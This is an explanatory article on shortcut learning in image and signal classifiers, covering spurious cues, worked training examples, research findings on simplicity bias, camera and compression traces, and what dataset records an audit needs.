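# Shortcut learning in recognition classifiers and how to audit for it

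## What a shortcut is, and why an ordinary test set hides it

A recognition classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow", "camel" or "pneumonia", to an image, a sound or another signal. Instead of writing its decision rule by hand, developers collect examples with known labels, called training data, and use an optimisation algorithm to adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. Most classifiers today are neural networks, in which layers of simple arithmetic units turn raw pixels or sound samples into a score for each label.

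A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental cue changes. An incidental cue is a feature that accompanies the label in the data but is not what the classifier is meant to recognise; many papers call this a "spurious feature". Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a classifier can find most cows by finding grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that label such pictures well but miss a cow on a beach. The intended features are those the designers want the classifier to use, here the look of the animal itself.

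### Training data, test data and shift

Developers usually shuffle their data, train on one part and hold back the rest. The held-back part is an internal test set, because it comes from the same sources as the training data. Statisticians call the two parts independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), because every example is a random draw from the same pool. An external test set contains data from sites, devices or periods that supplied no training data. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model is later given, whether it comes from a new scanner, season or country.

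The AUC (area under the curve) is a common summary of how a two-label classifier performs on a test. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.9, a diseased scan scores higher than a healthy one in nine out of ten random pairings. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all the sick patients were scanned on one scanner and all the healthy ones on another, a classifier that recognised the scanner could have an AUC of 1.

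Cues come to accompany labels partly through confounding, where a third factor influences both. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. A forecaster could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, even though changing the tides would not change the brightness. Bird photographs have the same structure, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). A bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so water in the background is correlated with the label.

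That link exists in nature, but others exist only in the dataset. If photographers had signed only the waterbird pictures, the signature would predict the label just as well. Simply enlarging the dataset is a poor remedy because, as Geirhos and colleagues argue, even very large and varied datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a classifier might learn into four sets, each inside the one before. Their toy task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

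| Set of rules | What a rule must do to belong | A rule for stars and moons that gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Nothing | Answer "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel |
| Rules that fit the training data | Label the training images correctly | Memorise each training image with its label |
| Rules that also pass an internal test | Label new images from the same pool correctly | Go by the object's location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller) |
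| The intended rule | Keep working when location or size changes | Go by shape |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard network of three fully connected layers to classify stars and moons. In every training image, a star appeared at the top right or bottom left, or a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout. When location no longer matched category, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify objects by their location. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the result depends on both the data and the architecture.

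The training and test images came from the same pool, in which location and shape agree on every image. A location rule and a shape rule therefore give identical answers on any test set drawn from that pool, however large, so no such test could have exposed the problem.

Real data is seldom that clean, but an imperfect pattern can hide a shortcut almost as well. The accuracies of two rules can differ by no more than the share of images on which they disagree. If 2% of the stars and moons broke the pattern, the location rule would still score 98%, and its 20 or so mistakes in a test of 1,000 images would look like the ordinary errors of a good classifier.

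D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that an internal test supports conclusions only about average performance on future data from the same distribution. They also showed that the problem extends well beyond toy examples. They repeatedly trained the same systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting models had equivalent internal scores, but in every application some diverged on stress tests, each designed to probe one particular behaviour. Two copies of a classifier with the same score may even rely on different shortcuts.

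Sometimes a model that uses the shortcut can outscore any model that ignores it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, the ink adds real information about the label, and a model must use it to get the best possible internal score. A team that keeps the highest-scoring model will then be selecting for the shortcut.

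Testing on systematically different data can expose a shortcut that an ordinary test set hides, but only if the shortcut depends on something the new data changes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising the size of the stars and moons would defeat the pixel-counting rule. The location rule would still work. An external test set from a second hospital with the same scanners and habits has the same weakness, because the new data may still contain the cue.

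### Overfitting, leakage and legitimate context

An overfitted classifier does badly on the internal test set because it relies on accidents of its training examples. The usual check for overfitting is therefore to look for a gap between training accuracy and internal test accuracy. This check doesn't reveal a shortcut, because a classifier that relies on one does well on the internal test set too.

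Label leakage occurs when a model is developed using information that will not be available when it is used. A random split may put scans of one patient in both the training and test sets, so the network can recognise the patient. Or an input may carry a trace of the answer, such as a note added after the diagnosis. Leakage makes the internal score too high as an estimate of how the model will perform in use. A pure shortcut leaves the score accurate for further photographs of the same sort, in which the classifier will find the same share of cows. The surgical ink is a form of leakage because it is a trace of the doctor's verdict and will be missing when the classifier should be helping someone to reach one. It is also a shortcut because it is a visible cue that a network can learn in place of the lesion.

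Context is sometimes fair evidence. *Navigating Shortcuts* argues this by reversing the bird task. If users want to sort pictures by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is the spurious one, even though the pixels and correlations are the same in both tasks. Texture is a harder case, since an animal's skin is part of the animal. Yet Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The fault there is that the networks use texture and ignore shape.

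*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a compact candidate, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the core part, the label and the spurious part are dependent in training but independent in deployment. This means that the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but only in training.

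This definition fits the surgical ink example very well but not the stars and moons, where shape already determines the label and location adds no information. Because it excludes that standard example, the definition is too narrow for an audit, where a large part of the problem is that a good rule and a bad one can work equally well.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, instead define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rightly objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. It calls a correlation spurious when the input feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and says a model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. This definition covers the ink, the stars and the birds, but applying it depends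 on what "intended" means.

### Who decides what is intended

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang went through 287 machine-learning papers to see how researchers actually make the judgement. Only 12 of them relied on the statistical meaning of "spurious", a correlation without causation. The others used more practical grounds, often several at once:

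- 126 papers objected that the correlation would not hold on new data.
- 104 objected that the feature was irrelevant to the task.
- 80 objected that using the correlation would do harm.
- 53 objected that a human would not use it.

People can judge the same cue differently depending on which of these grounds they use. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs often used in this research, 95% of the pictures of blond people show women, and classifiers trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Somebody who cares only about further celebrity photographs might accept that, but somebody who objects on principle to decisions based on gender would not, however stable the correlation. Similarity to human judgement is a doubtful standard in medicine, where, as Geirhos and colleagues observe, the aim may be to do better than people.

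Defining a shortcut as a rule that fails on new data is incomplete without saying which data, because every rule fails on some conceivable distribution. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which distributions they mean. A rule is a shortcut only relative to a stated task and a stated range of conditions. If these aren't given, two careful auditors can disagree about the same classifier and both be right.

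In many detection methods, according to *Navigating Shortcuts*, the software shows what the model relies on and a domain expert judges whether that is acceptable. This is sensible but incomplete. A dermatologist can judge whether an ink mark on the skin has anything to do with the disease, but clinic staff are better placed to know whether the ink will be there when somebody takes the photograph. Bell and Wang point to an earlier proposal that parties with differing interests, including developers and intended users, should define the stress tests together. That seems the better arrangement for a classifier whose mistakes affect people outside the development team. Even then, experts can judge only the cues they have been shown, and some cues are patterns almost invisible to the eye.

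### Clever Hans and the tanks

Researchers saw this problem in animals long before they saw it in software. In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. A commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans in large blinders and reported the results in *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907. Hans answered correctly in only two of the 35 tests where he certainly could not see the questioner, compared with 89% of the 56 tests where he could. In another 11 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner.

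The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the correct number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw it. People who watched closely but did not know what to look for never noticed it.

An earlier round of tests shows that a cue can seem unnecessary when it has not been fully removed. Von Osten's own blinders were too small, and Hans strained to look around them. In 39 of the 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner, and Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted such cases as tests without sight. By that count, Hans was right a little over half the time without sight, so he seemed not to need to see the questioner.

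In a popular machine learning fable, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network classified held-back photographs perfectly but failed on new ones, because the tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus helped to spread the story in 1992. *Detecting Tanks*, an attempt to find its source, notes that he called it a "legend" in one text and gave no reference.

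*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story that contradict one another on almost everything. The tanks are American, Soviet, or plywood. In some versions the sunny photos are the ones with tanks, in others they are the ones of empty woods, and in one the giveaway is how the film was developed. None of them leads back to a report of the experiment.

Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962–63, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither their 1964 paper nor his recollection mentions a failure, and a preparatory study for the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting, after a talk on tank detection some fifty years earlier, that the network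 had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay's best guess is that retelling turned his suggestion into an event. He may have been speaking about Kanal's project, but that is conjecture. Since the Army classified the reports, nobody can quite rule out a failure, but the story has no documented source and so is not suitable to cite as a case.

The same caution applies to the network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Researchers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. There are also documented cases of classifiers learning shortcuts by accident, including a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

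*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the fable exaggerates the danger, since classifiers usually get worse on new data but don't collapse. In one of its examples, from a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, a car recogniser's accuracy dropped from 57% to 36% on cars from another dataset. That drop is milder than the legend's fall to chance, but still a problem for anyone who had relied on the 57% figure. It is unclear from these figures how much of the drop came from incidental cues.

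## Why training picks up incidental cues

A classifier learns a shortcut when the training data contains an incidental cue that predicts the label and that cue is easier for the learning algorithm to use than the intended feature. A watermark on every picture of a horse meets the first condition, but if it is too faint for the network to pick up, the network won't learn it as a shortcut. The second condition depends on how training works, and a small example with two features shows much of this.

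### A worked example

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph of a cow or a camel. The label is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The first number represents the animal's shape, which is the intended feature, and always equals the label. The second represents the background, which is the incidental cue. It is +5 for grass and −5 for sand, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the photographs. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "cow" if the score is positive.

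Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for two labels equals log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right and large when the answer is both right and confident.

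When the weights start at zero, the first change to each weight is proportional to the average of its feature times the label. For the shape, that average is 1. For the background, it is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4. After this step, the background's weight is four times the shape's, so in every photograph the shape adds or subtracts 1 unit of score and the background 4 × 5 = 20. The background therefore determines every answer, although it is less reliable than the shape.

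| How often the background agrees with the label in the test | Accuracy after the first step | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in an internal test set | 90% | 100% |
| 50%, a random background | 50% | 100% |
| 10%, mostly reversed | 10% | 100% |

Long training corrects this shortcut because of the exceptions, the cows on sand and the camels on grass. Once the typical photographs have large margins, the loss on them is nearly flat and they have little further influence on the weights. The classifier still makes large errors on the exceptions, so they push the background's weight down and the shape's weight up. The background's contribution to the score peaks at about 2 and then shrinks, while the shape's contribution keeps growing. The two contributions become equal at about 1.4, and from then on the classifier labels every photograph correctly, whatever is behind the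 animal. Training reaches that point in about 100 steps with a step size of 0.1.

A developer could easily stop training too soon. Accuracy stays at 90% throughout those 100 steps, on both the training data and an internal test set, so the classifier seems to have finished learning. The only hint that it hasn't is that the loss keeps falling.

The repair also depends on the training data containing exceptions. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, gradient descent would keep raising the weights on shape and background in the ratio 1 to 5, and the background would count for 25 times as much as the shape however long training lasted. The shape alone must also be enough to tell the animals apart. If it were hard to make out in some pictures, the best-scoring rule would use the background too, as with the surgical ink around skin lesions.

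### Memorising the exceptions

Real photographs contain far more than two numbers, and the extra numbers give training another way to handle exceptions, by memorising them one by one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, ran an experiment much like the worked example, with noise added. Their cue had size 10 and agreed with the label 90% of the time in training. Each of the 1,000 training examples also included 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. After 50,000 passes through the data, the linear model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on a test where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

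The model had used the cue to classify examples that fitted the pattern and the random numbers to classify those that did not. Suppose training adds a small multiple of one exception's random numbers to the weights, with the sign of its label. The exception's own margin rises by about 298 times that multiple, because the dot product of its random numbers with themselves is about 298. The score of any other example typically shifts by only about 17 times the multiple (the square root of 298), in a random direction. Training can therefore correct an exception with little effect on the other examples, but the correction does not help the model classify a new exception, which has different random numbers.

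Gradient descent can produce a model that relies on an incidental cue even when the intended feature fits every training example. With cross-entropy loss and linearly separable data, it heads towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, and a large cue needs only a small weight. Puli and colleagues prove that this solution relies more on the cue than on the intended feature if the cue is large enough, the noise has enough dimensions and few enough examples contradict the cue. Their model had fewer weights than training examples, so excess size does not explain the result. When they switched to losses that discourage very large margins, the same kind of linear model reached nearly perfect test accuracy on the same task.

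Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, used almost the same numbers as the worked example, with a cue scaled up by 5 that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Without noise, the model first relied on the cue but later corrected this. With noise, the training loss reached zero, but the model kept failing on unseen exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found something similar in deep networks and traced the memorising to a small set of neurons. Interfering with these neurons sharply lowered accuracy on the exceptions but barely affected the other examples.

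If memorisation is the obstacle, the number of exceptions should matter as well as their share, since a handful is easier to memorise than thousands. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. It uses Waterbirds, a standard test collection in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Label and background define four groups, such as waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. When classifiers were trained on smaller random samples, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Random sampling reduces the number of exceptions but keeps their share about the same. A team that shrinks its dataset and watches only average accuracy can therefore make a shortcut worse without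 noticing.

### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, the cue is larger than the intended feature but no simpler, since a single weight can capture either. In photographs, the cue is usually much simpler as well. For example, a patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow seen from any angle. Researchers call the tendency of standard training to find simple rules "simplicity bias", and they often credit it with making neural networks work on new data at all.

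In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave a testable definition of a feature's simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use the feature as well as possible. A feature that is high for one label and low for the other needs one piece, while one whose values alternate between the labels in several bands needs more.

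They also built a version with images, placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with an automobile, and the other a 1 with a truck. The four networks they tested used only the digit. Randomising the digits scrambled the predictions, while randomising the photographs had no effect. One of the four networks reached 95.4% on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to classify.

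That dataset has no exceptions, so nothing in it could have corrected the networks. In a second, more troubling experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of the more complex features was right every time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, networks of the same sizes learned the complex ones perfectly. Training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, higher than is possible using the simple feature alone, so the networks had probably memorised most of the exceptions.

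Networks can pick up incidental cues even without memorising examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that was trained on fresh examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorise. The label depended on whether two bits were the same or different. Neither bit predicted the label alone, so the network had to combine them. A third bit, the cue, nearly always matched the label.

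The network learned the cue first, and exponentially fast. As in the worked example, most examples then had large margins and stopped influencing the weights, but this time the intended feature was still so weak that its growth stalled. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on exceptions, even with enough data to learn the two-bit rule if the cue were absent. In simulations with a larger share of exceptions, the network eventually learned the rule but kept the cue in a separate set of units. This result suggests that Bayat and colleagues' conclusion that a spurious correlation does its damage in combination with memorisation is too narrow.

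Longer training can even make a network rely more on simple features. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments on similar collages of digits and photographs. Changing the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input, steered the network towards one half of the collage or the other, so simplicity bias is not an inevitable result of gradient descent. With enough training, though, the network went back to relying mainly on the simple features. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) offers a related hypothesis, that networks trained to a very small loss may have a stronger simplicity bias. Long training fixed the worked example, but it cannot be relied on to work elsewhere.

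### Predictivity and availability

Large features and simple features are both easier for a model to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease of extraction "availability" and distinguish it from "predictivity", which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. In the worked example, the shape has a predictivity of 100% and the background 90%, but the background is more available.

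One study measured reliance on incidental cues by training models on data generated from two features, an intended one and a cue, and comparing each model with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Some reliance on a cue can be reasonable if it carries information, so the study counted only reliance beyond that of the best classifier, which it called shortcut bias. When the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the cue 85%, the networks preferred the cue once it was amplified enough. The bias grew with network depth.

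The same thing happened with images that each contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This may partly explain why backgrounds are such frequent shortcuts, since they usually fill more of the picture than the object does. When Hermann and colleagues made the background less available in the Waterbirds dataset, by enlarging the bird, covering parts of the background or removing its colour, accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings rose.

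Hermann and colleagues also report that linear models have almost no shortcut bias. This seems to contradict the worked example, probably because they measure bias after training, when a linear model has had the chance to correct its early preference for the larger feature. Their finding is harder to reconcile with the linear model of Puli and colleagues, which kept the shortcut for 50,000 passes. But in Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data, the two features make up the whole input, so the model had no extra noise it could use to memorise exceptions. Linear models avoid this bias only under conditions that real images don't meet.

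Their theory covers very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations. It predicts that when two features are equally predictive, a network with the standard activation function will favour the more available one. The predicted difference between the two features first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

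Predictivity and availability are also not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a cue's availability in trained networks and found that it rose as the cue agreed more closely with the label. When there were several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned later than the others, so the most available cue an auditor finds may not be the only one.

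Some of the preferences networks show among cues are predictable. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested networks on data where several cues worked equally well, and the networks tended to favour them in a consistent order, for example colour before orientation. With photographs of faces, they tended to rely on ethnicity more readily than age. A team can't assume that a network will use the harmless one of two equally good cues.

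### Cues that people cannot see

Some cues, unlike grass and skin colour, are invisible to people. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail. The traces it leaves depend on the overall quality setting and on chroma subsampling, which controls how much colour detail is kept. The camera model, aperture and exposure time also leave traces. All of these traces can act as cues if people tend to photograph or save certain subjects in certain ways.

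JPEG and camera settings vary with what an image shows. Stojnić and colleagues measured these associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the association between an image's class and its JPEG settings was 0.047 in the version with about 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000. For camera settings, they used LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, about 40 million of which include camera data, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

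They then tested whether such traces affect recognition. They classified each test image by finding the labelled examples most similar to it in the network's internal features. In one version, only examples of the correct class had the same JPEG settings as the test image. In the other, examples of the wrong classes had them instead. A network unaffected by the settings would be equally accurate in both versions, so the gap in accuracy measures its sensitivity to them. Networks trained on the larger ImageNet were consistently more sensitive than those trained on the smaller one.

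That comparison is weak evidence by itself. The two versions of ImageNet differ in much more than their JPEG settings, and Cramér's V tends to be higher by chance when there are more categories. Stojnić and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment that controlled the link between JPEG settings and class. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed a chosen share of the images with their class's settings and the rest with random settings, and trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on each resulting version of the dataset.

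As the link grew stronger, the settings became easier to read from the network's features and interfered more with recognition. A strong link lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images that paired class and settings as the training data did. A developer with only an internal test set would therefore have seen an improvement.

Weak links between JPEG settings and class labels caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. Since the natural link in ImageNet is weaker than most of those in the experiment, JPEG settings probably reduce accuracy only slightly in ordinary use of ImageNet models. The danger is greater for a small dataset in which, say, one hospital supplied most of the positive cases and saved its images in its own way.

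Although only JPEG settings were correlated with the classes, the network also became better at detecting resizing, camera make and aperture. It had apparently learned to pick up fine pixel-level traces in general. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, these traces were easy to detect in the early layers and faded in the deeper ones. When the JPEG settings were strongly correlated with the classes, the traces kept getting clearer from the first layer to the last. An audit that checks a classifier for one kind of processing may therefore give some warning about others.

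For camera settings, the researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION, with associations of 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396, and trained networks to match the images with their captions. The stronger the association, the more a change of camera type interfered with recognition, and the worse recognition was overall. Some of the overall decline may be due to a different mix of subjects, because the researchers built the strongest set by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings.

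Augmentation, which alters training images at random so that the network sees many versions of each, reduced the problem. Gaussian blur made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both sensitivities by a large factor. Accuracy also rose on altered versions of ImageNet, from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions. These augmentations work by destroying fine detail and colour, so they would be a poor choice for a classifier that needs either, such as one that grades skin lesions by their colour.

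### Architecture, pretraining and scale

A network's design affects how much it relies on incidental cues, but none of the three designs compared in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* avoided the problem. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added a small white square to each training image, in a different place for each class. When they tested on images without the square, convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, fully connected networks lost more, and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how to relate them, lost the most. The abstract reports that transformers without information about each patch's position did worst, but the results report the opposite.

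Suhail and colleagues also found that large training steps increased reliance on the square. Puli and colleagues found nearly the reverse on CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. Large steps combined with a strong penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points. The results may differ because CelebA contains some blond men, from whom a network can learn that gender is an unreliable cue, whereas the white square never pointed to the wrong class.

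Convolutional networks lose their advantage when the cue is strong enough. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) altered one pixel in each training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. A ResNet-18's accuracy on normal test images fell from 94.0% to 15.6%, where guessing would give 10%. Five other networks, including two transformers, ended between 11% and 23%. Evidently a small cue can be available if it is consistent and stands out from the pixels it replaces.

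Pretraining, in which a network first learns from other data, did not help either. Wu and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 that could already classify clean CIFAR-10 images. After further training on the altered images, it still came to rely on the pixel, even though a network trained on clean images labels 99.5% of the altered ones correctly. The bird classifiers of Dharmasiri and colleagues had also been pretrained, on ImageNet.

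Image-text models, of which CLIP is the best known, are pretrained on hundreds of millions of images with their captions. They can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a truck" and choosing the closest. The training images have captions rather than single labels, but incidental cues can still appear alongside particular words in the captions.

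Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of these models, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars consists of composite pictures of a city or country car against a city or country background, with a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that larger models always do better, and 0 means there is no relation.

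| Results of Sarridis and colleagues | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size increases | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Comparisons that improved / worsened | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

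The last row suggests that model size has no dependable effect on UrbanCars performance. Sarridis and colleagues emphasise that larger models did worse on average, but the comparisons split almost evenly, with enormous single changes in both directions, so the average depends on a few large falls. Larger models tended to be more accurate on pictures where the background and the second object both matched the car (a correlation of 0.52), but the correlation was only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Larger models seem to get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right, and this may explain why size has no dependable effect.

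The amount of training data was a steadier predictor. The paper also attributes gains of up to 25 points to careful data selection, but that figure comes from comparing averages over models that differ in other ways. It also reports a closer comparison, between a filtered and an unfiltered selection of about a billion images from the same source. Worst-group accuracy was much higher with filtering on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%) but the same on UrbanCars (62.0%), so selection can evidently help with one cue but not another.

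Low accuracy on unusual pictures is also an imperfect sign of a shortcut. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested 18 variants of CLIP, notes that a model may instead be confusing similar classes. Some errors on UrbanCars, for example, could come from difficulty telling the cars apart. Using a different set of phrases also raised the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19, so the wording matters too. The study leaves out commercial models and anything above 3.6 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may behave differently.

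Anyone choosing among the models it does cover gets little guidance from ordinary accuracy. Three of them score 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars are 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6%, respectively.

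## What to record about the data and the model before an audit

The simplest check for a shortcut is to count how often a suspected cue appears with each label. This requires a record of the cue for every sample, such as which scanner produced each image. People can sometimes fill in a missing record by looking through the images, but this is slow and doesn't work for cues they can't see.

Early COVID-19 classifiers show how much can go unnoticed when records are missing or vague. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one. Its 408 positive chest X-rays came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and other web images, and its 112,120 negatives came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the label perfectly. The classifier did well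 on an internal test set but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. It had relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body, because their style differed between the sources.

A column recording each example's source would have exposed this problem before training, but would not have fixed it. The American hospital contributed no positive cases, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the hospital from that of the disease.

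DeGrave and colleagues also tried a dataset that seemed better because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain and the same research team. Classifiers trained on it again did well on images from the same dataset and badly on images from elsewhere. The negatives came from one hospital, while the positives came from a wider range of hospitals and a different period. A record reading "Valencia region" would have been true of every image but too coarse to show these differences.

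### What to keep for each sample

| Attribute | How it can come to follow the label |
|---|---|
| Site | One hospital treats the most serious cases |
| Device, down to the individual unit | Staff use a portable scanner for patients too ill to move |
| Settings, such as the angle of view or sampling rate | Technicians position very sick patients differently |
| Date | Positives come from an outbreak, negatives from an older archive |
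| File processing (format, compression, cropping, software) | One source crops its images out of published papers |
| Annotator, and what they could see when labelling | One person labels most of the positives and draws on the images |
| Recruitment route | Positives come from a specialist clinic, negatives from healthy volunteers |
| Code for the person or object shown | Several images of one patient share a label |

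These attributes have to be recorded for each sample. If the documentation says only that the hospital used five scanners, an auditor can't check whether the scanner is correlated with the label. Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets*, found that some datasets give the scanner's make and model for each image, while others describe the hardware only in general terms.

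Cameras and scanners often write their settings into the file, but converting or anonymising the file can erase them. It is safest to copy the settings before doing either and to keep the original files, which also preserve the kind of compression traces Stojnić and colleagues studied.

Missing values need an explicit "unknown" rather than a blank, because missingness can also correlate with the label. If a busy emergency department seldom fills in the device field and also supplies most of the positive cases, "unknown" will predict the disease.

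### What to keep for the whole set

A description of the dataset as a whole should also cover its purpose, its exclusions, the source of its labels and any duplicates.

A dataset's original purpose matters because people reuse data. A collection made to study severe disease may contain no mild cases, which becomes a problem if someone uses it to train a screening tool.

Excluding samples can create a new cue. Suppose a team discards blurred images of healthy patients but keeps blurred images of sick ones because sick patients are scarce. Blur then predicts illness, so the team should record how many samples it removed for each label and why.

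The source of the labels affects how an auditor interprets a failed test. In the COVID-19 study, the images from scientific papers were likely to show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look clear. The fall in performance might have come from this change in what "positive" meant. DeGrave and colleagues could check this because the Spanish data also included radiologists' findings. When they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, performance still fell.

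Duplicates often enter a dataset when people merge collections that share a source, and the same image can then end up in both the training and test sets. Galanty and colleagues warn that undocumented changes between versions of a dataset can cause the same problem. A list of sources, a version history and a digital fingerprint of each file make exact copies easy to find, but not cropped or recompressed ones.

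### Datasheets for datasets

The best-known template for describing a dataset is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled it on the sheets that accompany electronic components. It has about fifty questions, grouped under motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Many concern consent, licensing or upkeep. The following bear most directly on shortcuts:

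- How did the creators choose the samples, and do these represent the larger set they came from?
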